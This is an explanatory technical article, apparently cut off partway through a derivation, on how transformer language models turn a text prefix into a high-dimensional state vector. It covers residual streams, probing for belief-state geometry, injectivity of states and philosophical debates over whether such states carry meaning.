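# How language models represent meaning as points in a high-dimensional space, and why the shape of that space is hard to describe

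## How a language model turns a prefix into a state

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A chatbot uses such a model to write by picking one continuation according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the calculation. Between the text and the probabilities, the model works only with lists of numbers. Almost all current models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and in a large transformer each of these lists holds a few thousand numbers. Such a list is a vector, and its entries can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

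Researchers have found that texts that call for similar continuations tend to end up close together in the space, and that some properties of a text correspond to directions in it. They disagree about whether the usual geometric words (distance, dimension, direction, surface) fit, partly because they measure different vectors. A transformer computes many vectors for even a short text. The six words *She poured the tea into the* are enough to show where these vectors come from.

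### Tokens and embedding vectors

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each word here becomes one token, so the model receives six tokens. The prefix is the sequence of tokens the model has read so far.

The first step is a plain lookup. The model holds a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row contains $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model. The row for a token is its embedding vector. Both occurrences of "the" get the same row, so at this stage nothing distinguishes the article before "tea" from the one at the end. The order of the words has to enter somewhere too. In the textbook version, which Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*,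 writes down, the model adds a vector for the position:

$$h_i^{(0)} = e_{x_i} + p_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $e_{x_i}$ is its embedding, and $p_i$ is the vector for that position. Many recent models drop $p_i$ and encode position during attention instead.

### What the layers add

From here on each position has a running vector of $d$ numbers, and the layers of the model change it by addition. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each adds its output to what is already there:

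$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. They prefer this name to "embedding", which other researchers also use, because the vector at a position often holds information about tokens at other positions. In the example, the vector above the last "the" starts out as a vector for that word, but later layers add information about other tokens.

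Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side, and each head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position (the running vector, after a rescaling) by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. For position $i$ the head then compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

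$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $m$ is the length of the query, often 64 or 128. The output of the head at position $i$ is $W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, a weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix to bring it back to $d$ numbers. If a head at the last "the" puts a weight of 0.6 on "tea" and 0.3 on "poured" (made-up figures), then most of what it adds there comes from those two words. The restriction to $j \le i$ means that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

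The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that lengthens it (typically fourfold, according to Elhage and colleagues), applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to $d$ numbers. The network can only combine information that is already at that position, which is why it alternates with attention.

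Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers, which converts the embedding of the last token directly into a prediction. At best, this model can reproduce how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given *She poured the tea into the*, it could use only the frequencies of words that follow "the" in English generally, which include nearly any noun. The information that makes "cup" likelier than "government" is in the earlier words, and a transformer needs attention to carry it to the last position.

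### From the last vector to probabilities

After the last layer the model takes the vector at the last position and normalises it. The common recipe, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor:

$$h = \gamma \odot \frac{h_n^{(L)}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(h_{n,j}^{(L)}\right)^2}}$$

where $n$ is the last position, $L$ the number of layers, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Before the factors $\gamma$ come in, the result always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a model of width 4,096. Doubling the incoming vector would therefore change nothing in the prediction.

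A second table now does its work. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary it holds an unembedding vector $w_t$, again of $d$ numbers. The inner product of $w_t$ with $h$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products) gives the logit of the token, its score before the scores become probabilities:

$$\ell_t(h) = \langle w_t, h \rangle + b_t$$

The constant $b_t$ is zero in many models. Some architectures use one table for both jobs, so that $w_t = e_t$. The softmax function then turns the logits into the next-token distribution, a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

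$$p(t \mid h) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(h))}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\ell_{t'}(h))}$$

In a toy example, the vocabulary contains only "cup", "pot" and "sink", and their logits after the tea prefix are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. "Cup" is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "pot" because its logit is 2 higher, and adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities.

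To compare two such distributions $p$ and $q$, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that after *She emptied the tea into the* the logits are 2, 2 and 3, which gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The divergence from the first distribution to the second is then 0.99, and from the second to the first 1.35. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is still the natural measure for a language model, because training works by reducing a KL divergence. Training adjusts every number in the model's tables and matrices to lower the average of $-\ln p$ for the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. That average is the sum of the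 unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence from the true next-token frequencies to the model's distribution, so training can lower the average only by shrinking the divergence.

### Which vector is the state

From here on, a state is the vector $h_n^{(\ell)}$ of $d$ numbers that a model computes at the last token of a prefix, at a given layer. A model with 32 layers therefore produces a series of states for *She poured the tea into the*, starting with the embedding of "the". The final state is the normalised vector $h$, from which the model directly computes the logits. The activation space of a layer is the space of all vectors that could occur at that layer, and the states that prefixes actually produce occupy some part of it.

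The model's record of the text includes more than the final state. Once the program picks a next token, say "cup", the token goes back in as position seven, and attention at that position draws on the keys and values of positions one to six. The model computed those at each layer from the residual streams at the earlier positions and stored them in the key-value cache. In a standard transformer, no later position uses the final state. It yields one distribution and affects the rest of the text only through the token the program picks. States at lower layers feed the prediction at their own position and also supply later positions through their keys and values. Two prefixes could in principle have identical final states and still lead to different texts a sentence later, because their caches differ.

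The cache also grows with the prefix, while a state is the same size after six tokens as after a million. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives figures for a model of width 5,120 that the Chinese company DeepSeek designed to store as little as possible. One state of that model takes up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The part of the cache that spans the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 megabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token. The design also shows that later tokens need not draw on the top of the stack. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the vectors that earlier positions held after layer 20.

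Some designs replace part of the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one such scheme, Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention. The company's Kimi K3 model uses it in 69 of 93 layers, while the other 24 still attend over the full prefix. The running summary is stored separately inside the attention layers and is not the vector this report calls a state.

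### Widths, vocabularies and newer designs

Companies that release their models' weights also publish the dimensions. The figures below for Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss come from *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), which used versions of these models with extra training on Japanese. The figures for the two 2026 models come from DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3*.

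| Model | Released | Width $d$ | Layers | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 4,096 | 32 | 128,256 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 3,584 | 42 | 256,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 2,880 | 24 | 201,088 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 7,168 | 61 | about 128,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 7,168 | 93 | about 160,000 |

Width has grown much more slowly than parameter count. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its tables and matrices) and a width of 1,600. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly two thousand times as many, but is only four and a half times as wide. Every model in the table has between about 18 and 71 times as many tokens as coordinates, so the logits cannot vary independently. In Kimi K3, about 160,000 logits are all computed from 7,168 numbers.

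The two newest models depart from the plain residual stream, in which every layer's output is added with the same weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that the vector in the plain version grows longer with depth, so each layer's share shrinks. DeepSeek-V4 runs four streams in parallel at each position. In the Pro version, a position carries 28,672 numbers between layers, but each layer takes in a single weighted mix of the streams, which has 7,168 numbers. Kimi K3 replaces the running sum with a weighted average, whose weights come from a softmax much like the one in attention. It groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each step averages at most nine vectors: the embedding, the summaries of finished blocks and the current block's partial sum. The machine-learning researcher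 Sebastian Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this improves quality slightly but consistently and raises training cost by about 4%.

For such models, "the state at layer 30" is best read as the vector that the layer takes in. The final state is still one vector of width $d$. Most of what researchers know about the geometry of states comes from smaller models of the plain kind. For example, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) analysed seven open models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers.

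### Why a table of prefixes is impossible

The embedding step is a lookup, but the whole model can't be one, because there are too many prefixes to store a vector for each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prefixes of 20 tokens. Even if only one in $10^{50}$ made sense, $10^{50}$ would remain, and Kimi K3 has fewer than $10^{13}$ parameters. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which can contain at most $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ different runs of 20 tokens. Nearly every long prefix that a model processes in use is therefore absent from its training data.

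A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take $2^{65{,}536}$ values, roughly $10^{19{,}728}$, which is more than enough to give each of the $10^{100}$ prefixes its own point. But a few thousand coordinates are too few to assign one to each prefix, or even to each word in the vocabulary, so the same coordinates have to serve for all texts. And because the model cannot store the points, it has to compute them, using the same matrices for every prefix, including *She poured the coffee into the* and the prefix about tea.

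Some real models do contain tables beyond the embeddings. V4.1-Flash has a component named Engram, which uses 196 billion parameters to store vectors for runs of two, three and four tokens, but not for longer runs. Each of its tables has about 16 million entries. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion pairs, so many different runs have to share an entry, and the model uses eight tables for each length to tell them apart.

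A table works well for single words, and the idea of meaning as a point in space developed from such tables. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a neural network that learned a vector for each word together with the probabilities of word sequences. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google presented in 2013, made word vectors popular. It trains a small network to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, and keeps one vector per word, typically of several hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, and some relations can be computed by arithmetic. For example, the vector for "brother", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to "sister". But each word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share a point. The variant that predicts a word from its neighbours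 also adds the neighbours' vectors together, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input. Later systems such as ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, computed a new vector for each word based on its sentence. The state of a prefix is even less tied to a single word. It depends on every token so far and on their order, and training shapes it to predict what comes next, so the vector at the last "the" in the example has less to do with the word "the" than with cups and teapots.

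## In what sense a state carries meaning

The claim that a state carries the meaning of a prefix is vague until we specify when two prefixes mean the same thing. Research on language models mostly borrows its answer from 1950s linguistics. Zellig Harris defined a word's distribution as the total of the environments in which it occurs, and J. R. Firth popularised the idea that we can tell what a word means from the words it usually appears with. Under what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, words with similar distributions have similar meanings. "Cup" and "mug" occur in much the same sentences, so word2vec places them close together. A prefix already contains everything the language model has read, so its environment consists only of the text that can follow it, through to the end.

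### When two prefixes have the same future

This gives the idea an exact form. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if every continuation is equally probable after both:

$$u \sim v \quad \text{if} \quad P(c \mid u) = P(c \mid v) \ \text{ for every finite sequence of tokens } c$$

The probability of a continuation $c$ is the product of the next-token probabilities along it, so a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, although nobody could list them all.

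Computer scientists first studied a simpler case, in which a continuation is either allowed or forbidden. One example is the set of strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of b's. The beginnings "ab" and "bbb" both become acceptable when followed by any string with an odd number of b's, so a machine that checks these strings can treat them alike. It only has to store whether the number of b's so far is odd or even. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that, for any language a machine with finitely many states can check, the smallest such machine has exactly one state for each class of equivalent beginnings.

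*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) replaces the yes-or-no rule with probabilities. It groups histories that have the same distribution of futures and calls each group a causal state. One can approach these groups in stages. Grouping histories by the distribution of the next symbol gives the coarsest partition, looking two symbols ahead splits some of the groups, and so on until all histories in a group have the same distribution of futures of any length. There may be infinitely many groups at the end, because the formal definition in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* puts no limit on their number.

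Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, turn this into a proposal about meaning itself. For them the meaning of a text $x$ is the function that gives, for every text $c$, the probability that $c$ extends $x$:

$$h^x(c) = \pi(c \mid x)$$

In their illustration, the function for "red" has the value 0.02 at "red firetruck", 0.00001 at "red idea" and 0 at "blue sky", which doesn't contain "red". Such functions support a kind of logic. In a simplified version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains both "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". The implication fails in the context of "ruby". The construction is purely theoretical, and Bradley and colleagues grant that a reader may doubt whether a probability distribution over all possible texts makes sense. It also never gives two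 different texts the same meaning, because $h^x$ is the only function with the value 1 at $x$. Finding synonyms requires comparing only what comes after each text.

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, did that with real models. They sample 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens after each of two sentences, pool the 40, and ask how probable the model finds each one after either sentence. With $M_u(t)$ for the average (geometric mean) probability per token of continuation $t$ after $u$, the distance is

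$$d(u,v) = \mathbb{E}_t \, \bigl|\ln M_u(t) - \ln M_v(t)\bigr|$$

A continuation with an average of 0.3 after one sentence and 0.1 after the other contributes $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

They then compared these distances with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, on seven standard datasets. With Falcon-7B, the average rank correlation (times 100) was 65.7, compared with 22.4 when they used only the distribution of the next token after each sentence. They attribute the lower score to common words like "The", which are often the most likely next token whatever the sentence was about. Part of the gap may come from the measures used, since the next-token baseline used cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and the trajectories used differences of logarithms, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. GPT-2, a far smaller and older model, reached 49.3 with trajectories.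 SimCSE, which had extra training specifically for comparing sentences, reached 76.3.

Continuations can also express one-way relations, such as "poodle" falling under "dog", which a distance cannot express because it is the same in both directions. Liu and colleagues tested whether the contexts that suit one word lie within those that suit the other. They identified the more general word 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the model, which is a real but fairly weak signal.

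All of this concerns what a model predicts over many steps. None of it shows that the information sits in any single vector.

### The same next word and a different future

Consider two prefixes that differ in one character:

- *The museum bought the portrait (then in a private*
- *The museum bought the portrait [then in a private*

The next word is almost certainly "collection" in both texts. A token or two later they differ, because one needs a round closing bracket and the other a square one.

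Two prefixes can have the same next-token distribution and still differ greatly in what follows, as a made-up example shows. Suppose both prefixes give "collection" a probability of 0.9 and agree on every other next token, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. Suppose also that after "collection" the first text continues with ")" with probability 0.7 and with "]" with probability 0.001, the second has these probabilities swapped, and everything else is the same. The divergence at that step is $0.7 \ln 700 - 0.001 \ln 700 \approx 4.6$. Divergences add up along a text, each weighted by the probability of reaching that step, so the divergence over two tokens is at least $0.9 \times 4.6 \approx 4.1$. That is about four times the divergence between the two tea sentences in the earlier example.

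A recurrent network passes a single vector from each word to the next, so its state at "private" must contain the type of bracket or that information is lost. A transformer's state at "private" need not contain it, because attention at "collection" can fetch the bracket from the cache, and no later position uses the final state at "private". Whether the states of a trained transformer distinguish prefixes with equal next-token distributions is therefore an empirical question.

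### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data from hidden Markov models, so that they knew the right answer in advance. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few hidden states, which belong to the source of the data and not to the transformer. At each step, the process moves from one hidden state to another and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens.

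Their simplest example repeats a cycle of three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit the result of a fair coin toss. An observer who knows the rule but joins midway has to infer the position in the cycle. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is that list of probabilities, and the entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process in hidden state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to $j$, then on seeing $x$ the belief becomes

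$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, only makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

The observer starts by giving each position a probability of one third. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the coin toss comes next, because if the 0 had been the coin toss, the next token would have been 0. After 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token is therefore 0 with probability one half after either history. But the token after that is certain to be 0 after the first history, and has only a one-quarter chance of being 0 after the second. Like the brackets, the two histories give the same distribution for the next token but different distributions for what follows it.

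A belief over three hidden states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In a process called Mess3, which has three such states and the tokens A, B and C, no token ever makes the hidden state certain, but each shifts the belief by its own rule. Each rule maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Applying the rules repeatedly gives copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. This prediction is useful because such a shape is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

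The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 had four layers with one attention head each, a width of 64 and a context of ten tokens. It received only tokens. They ran every possible input through it, recorded the residual stream $a$ after the last layer, computed the correct belief $b$ for each input, and fitted a linear map with a constant term, $b \approx Wa + c$. When they applied this map to the 64-number vectors, the resulting points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

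Three controls make it hard to dismiss the fractal as an artefact of the fitting, which is a risk because a linear fit from 64 numbers can produce impressive pictures from very little. The shape emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fit put every point in the middle of the triangle.

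Mess3 doesn't settle the question of the brackets, because in this process the distances between next-token distributions follow the distances between beliefs, and a vector from which the model computes the next-token distribution has to contain that distribution. The more informative experiment used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they agree). This process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which share a next-token distribution.

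Here no single layer's residual stream, including the last layer's, contained the beliefs in linear form, but the vectors of all layers at a position, joined into one long vector, did. Distances between the beliefs recovered from this long vector matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token distributions. So the transformer distinguishes histories that call for the same next token, but the distinction is spread over several layers and fades by the last one. This result calls for some caution because the long vector gives the linear map several times as many numbers to work with, there are at most 2,046 strings of up to ten bits to fit, and the shuffling and hold-out controls that Shai and colleagues describe concern Mess3 rather than this process.

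They argue that training on the next token also preserves information about later tokens, because a difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference in the next token, and a model that has lost that information by then predicts less accurately. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, but they concede that the implication is much less obvious for transformers. As related evidence from ordinary language, they cite Koyena Pal and colleagues, who found that a residual stream is most informative about far-off tokens somewhere in the middle layers. The linear form of the beliefs is a separate finding, because the task does not require it. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without holding the beliefs in linear form. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and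 colleagues (2025) later analysed one-layer transformers and found that attention performs an approximate version of the belief update, because it has to combine the contributions of earlier tokens in parallel rather than one after another.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to English. The processes studied had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. If text has a hidden process behind it, that process has far more states than any model has dimensions, so a model could represent probabilities over those states only in compressed form. Compression would be easy if the process had independent parts. A probability distribution over the 1,024 joint answers to ten yes-or-no questions takes 1,023 numbers to describe in general, but only ten if the answers are independent. The facts behind a novel or a contract are not independent, though, and nobody can compute the correct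 probabilities for real text to check a model against them.

### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical proof of a stronger claim about what states contain, that two different prompts almost never produce the same state at the last token. (An injective function never gives two inputs the same output.) If so, the state at "private" does contain the type of bracket after all, along with every other detail of the prefix.

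The proof treats the model as a function of its parameters $\theta$. Fix two prompts $u$ and $v$, write $r$ for the state at the last token after the last layer, and consider

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(u;\theta) - r(v;\theta) \rVert^2$$

Every component of a standard transformer is real-analytic, meaning that around each point it equals a convergent power series, so $D$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the parameters can make the state equal to the token's embedding plus the position vector, with different embeddings for the two tokens. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first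 mismatch. So $D$ is not zero everywhere, and random starting parameters make it zero with probability zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training cannot push the parameters onto the bad set. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of parameter space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of these prompts at once.

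The theorem's assumptions are mild: smooth activation functions, starting values from a continuous distribution, step sizes between 0 and 1, and a finite number of steps. It covers gradient descent on the full data or in batches, but developers usually train large models with more elaborate optimisers. Someone can still cause a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

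A more important limitation for real machines is that the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. At 16 bits per number, a state of Llama 3.1 8B has only the $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values counted earlier. There are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts far longer ones, so some different prompts must share exactly the same state. Sampling has almost no chance of finding such prompts, so this doesn't undermine the experiments, but it does mean that only the idealised model is lossless.

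In the experiments, the researchers compared the states of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, about five billion pairs per model, and found no collision. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, which made more than 343 billion pairs. Again nothing collided. The smallest distances in the five-billion-pair test are more interesting than the absence of zeros:

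| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

Any distance below 0.000001 counted as a collision. A distance of 0.001 is a thousand times that threshold, but it is still very small. The theorem guarantees only that the distance is above zero. The scale of the distances also differs between models, so the 9.020 for Phi-4-mini doesn't show that it separates prompts better than Llama does.

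If different texts always produce different states, one can in principle work backwards from a state to its text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm that requires the states at all positions of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and finds the second in the same way, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovering the text from the last state alone is possible in theory, but they offer no efficient way to do it.

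In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also tried to recover prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, but they searched the continuous space of embeddings and only looked for a matching token at the end. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% when they allowed 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps. The failures were mostly common function words, which lie in crowded regions of the embedding table, and the right token was usually near the top of the candidate list. The method recovered content words almost perfectly. The difficulty was that the search often ended near the correct embedding instead of on it, even though the hidden states themselves were distinct.

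### Why sameness of meaning has to be closeness

Injectivity is very little evidence that a state carries meaning. A cryptographic hash function, the kind websites use to store passwords, also gives different texts different outputs for all practical purposes, but those outputs don't carry the texts' meaning. Its outputs for "She poured the tea into the" and "She poured the coffee into the" are as far apart as its outputs for two unrelated sentences.

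The same problem affects a measure that Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, uses. Zhang defines the information surplus of a state as what it contains about later tokens beyond the next one, and connects it with the success of systems that draft several tokens at once from a single state. In terms of mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), the surplus for two tokens is the second term in

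$$I(H; W_1, W_2) = I(H; W_1) + I(H; W_2 \mid W_1)$$

where $H$ is the state and $W_1$, $W_2$ are the next two tokens. But if the state determines the prefix, then it contains everything the prefix does about the future, and so would a hash. The drafting systems succeed because a small network can extract the information cheaply, which mutual information doesn't measure.

If prefixes had to be exactly equivalent to share a meaning, nearly every prefix in ordinary language would have a meaning of its own. Hardly any two different prefixes are equivalent, because a text can always go on to quote itself. For example, the continuation "cup. I said tea, not coffee" is more probable after the sentence about tea than after the sentence about coffee.

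The remaining sense of carrying meaning is a matter of degree. Two prefixes are close in meaning if their continuations have similar probabilities, as in Liu and colleagues' distance measure. A model's states carry that meaning to the extent that prefixes with similar continuations get nearby states. The belief experiments fit this reading well, since they found points arranged in the vectors with the right ones near each other.

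### Whether text alone can give meaning

Many linguists would object that the discussion so far has been about predicting text, which is different from meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), and Liu and colleagues treat it as the main argument against their own approach.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across, and these concern something outside language.
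2. The training data of a language model consist of expressions only.
3. A learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out the relation.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the third step with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can take the place of one of them in small talk. Then the other writes that a bear is attacking, describes a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot give a useful reply.

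The octopus story no longer works well as a prediction about behaviour, because modern training sets include a great deal of text about bears and sticks. But its argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. It depends on the third step, and the belief experiments bear directly on that. Those transformers received only tokens and still came to encode probabilities over the hidden states that produced them, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about the structure of one side of a relation from the other side alone.

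Tokens cannot reveal everything about the process that generates them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same tokens, so tokens can at best determine the smallest such structure. Tokens also don't determine what the hidden states are. For example, a cycle of three steps might be a traffic light or a waltz. A defender of Bender and Koller can say that this is the gap they had in mind. The theoretical results that Liu and colleagues review are also mixed. William Merrill and colleagues argue that models without access to the world cannot fully reproduce semantic relations. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that models can do so for artificial languages in which every expression means the same in all contexts, but suggest that natural language's dependence on context is an obstacle.

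In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue against the first step. They start from conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. The words "unicorn" and "although" are both meaningful, even though neither refers to anything. If meaning depends at least partly on these relations, a model can learn it from text, which is full of evidence about which statements support, exclude or lead to which others. On this view, the second and third steps are wrong to judge whether a model has meanings by its training data or its objective. One has to examine how the model's internal states relate to each other, so the geometry of those states is part of the evidence.

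The two sides disagree less than it seems. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning, and a role theorist still has to explain how the word "bear" comes to be about bears. Piantadosi and Hill's claim is enough for studying states, because a state can carry information about what may follow, and about the situation a text describes, whether or not anything in the model connects that situation with the world.

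### When an activation counts as a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes that part of a model must do more than carry information about a property to represent it. The rest of the model must also use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

In the bracket example, a researcher could test for information by collecting many states from inside round brackets and many from inside square ones, then training a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier has to be simple because injectivity guarantees that some function of the state, however complicated, will recover any property of the prefix. To test for use, the researcher would change a state so that the classifier's output switches from round to square, and check whether the model goes on to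 write "]". If it still writes ")", then the state contained the information but the model didn't use it, and presumably got the bracket type from the cache instead.

To test whether the state can be wrong, the researcher would look for prefixes that confuse the model, perhaps a long passage with nested brackets. If the classifier gives "round" inside a square bracket and the model then writes the wrong closing bracket, the state has misrepresented the text. Without such cases, one could redescribe any supposed mistake as a correct record of some other property.

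The fractal in the residual stream meets the first condition convincingly, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses it to update its beliefs. In their setting, a state would misrepresent if the linear map recovered one belief from it when the tokens warranted another, and the network's predictions then fit the wrong belief. A belief of one half is not an error when the evidence supports nothing better.

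## Why nearby final states give similar next-word probabilities

Two final states that lie close together give similar next-token distributions, even in a transformer with random weights. This is because the model computes the distribution from the final state with an inner product followed by a softmax, and a small enough change in the state can't change the resulting probabilities much. The design doesn't guarantee the converse, since states far apart can also give almost the same distribution. When similar predictions do come from nearby states, that is a result of training.

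### A bound that holds for any weights

Let the final state move from $h$ to $h+\delta$, and write $x_t = \langle w_t, \delta \rangle$ for the change this makes in the logit of token $t$. Dividing one softmax formula by the other gives the change in log-probability:

$$\ln p(t \mid h+\delta) - \ln p(t \mid h) = x_t - \ln \sum_s p(s \mid h)\, e^{x_s}$$

The last term is the same for every token. It is the logarithm of a weighted average of the $e^{x_s}$, so it lies between the smallest $x_s$ and the largest, and no log-probability can change by more than the gap between those two. For any two tokens the gap is $\langle w_t - w_s, \delta \rangle$, which is at most the distance between their unembedding vectors times the length of the step. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two unembedding vectors in the vocabulary, then for every token

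$$\bigl|\ln p(t \mid h+\delta) - \ln p(t \mid h)\bigr| \le D\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is the average drop in log-probability, weighted by the old probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) = \ln \sum_s p(s \mid h)\, e^{x_s} - \sum_s p(s \mid h)\, x_s$$

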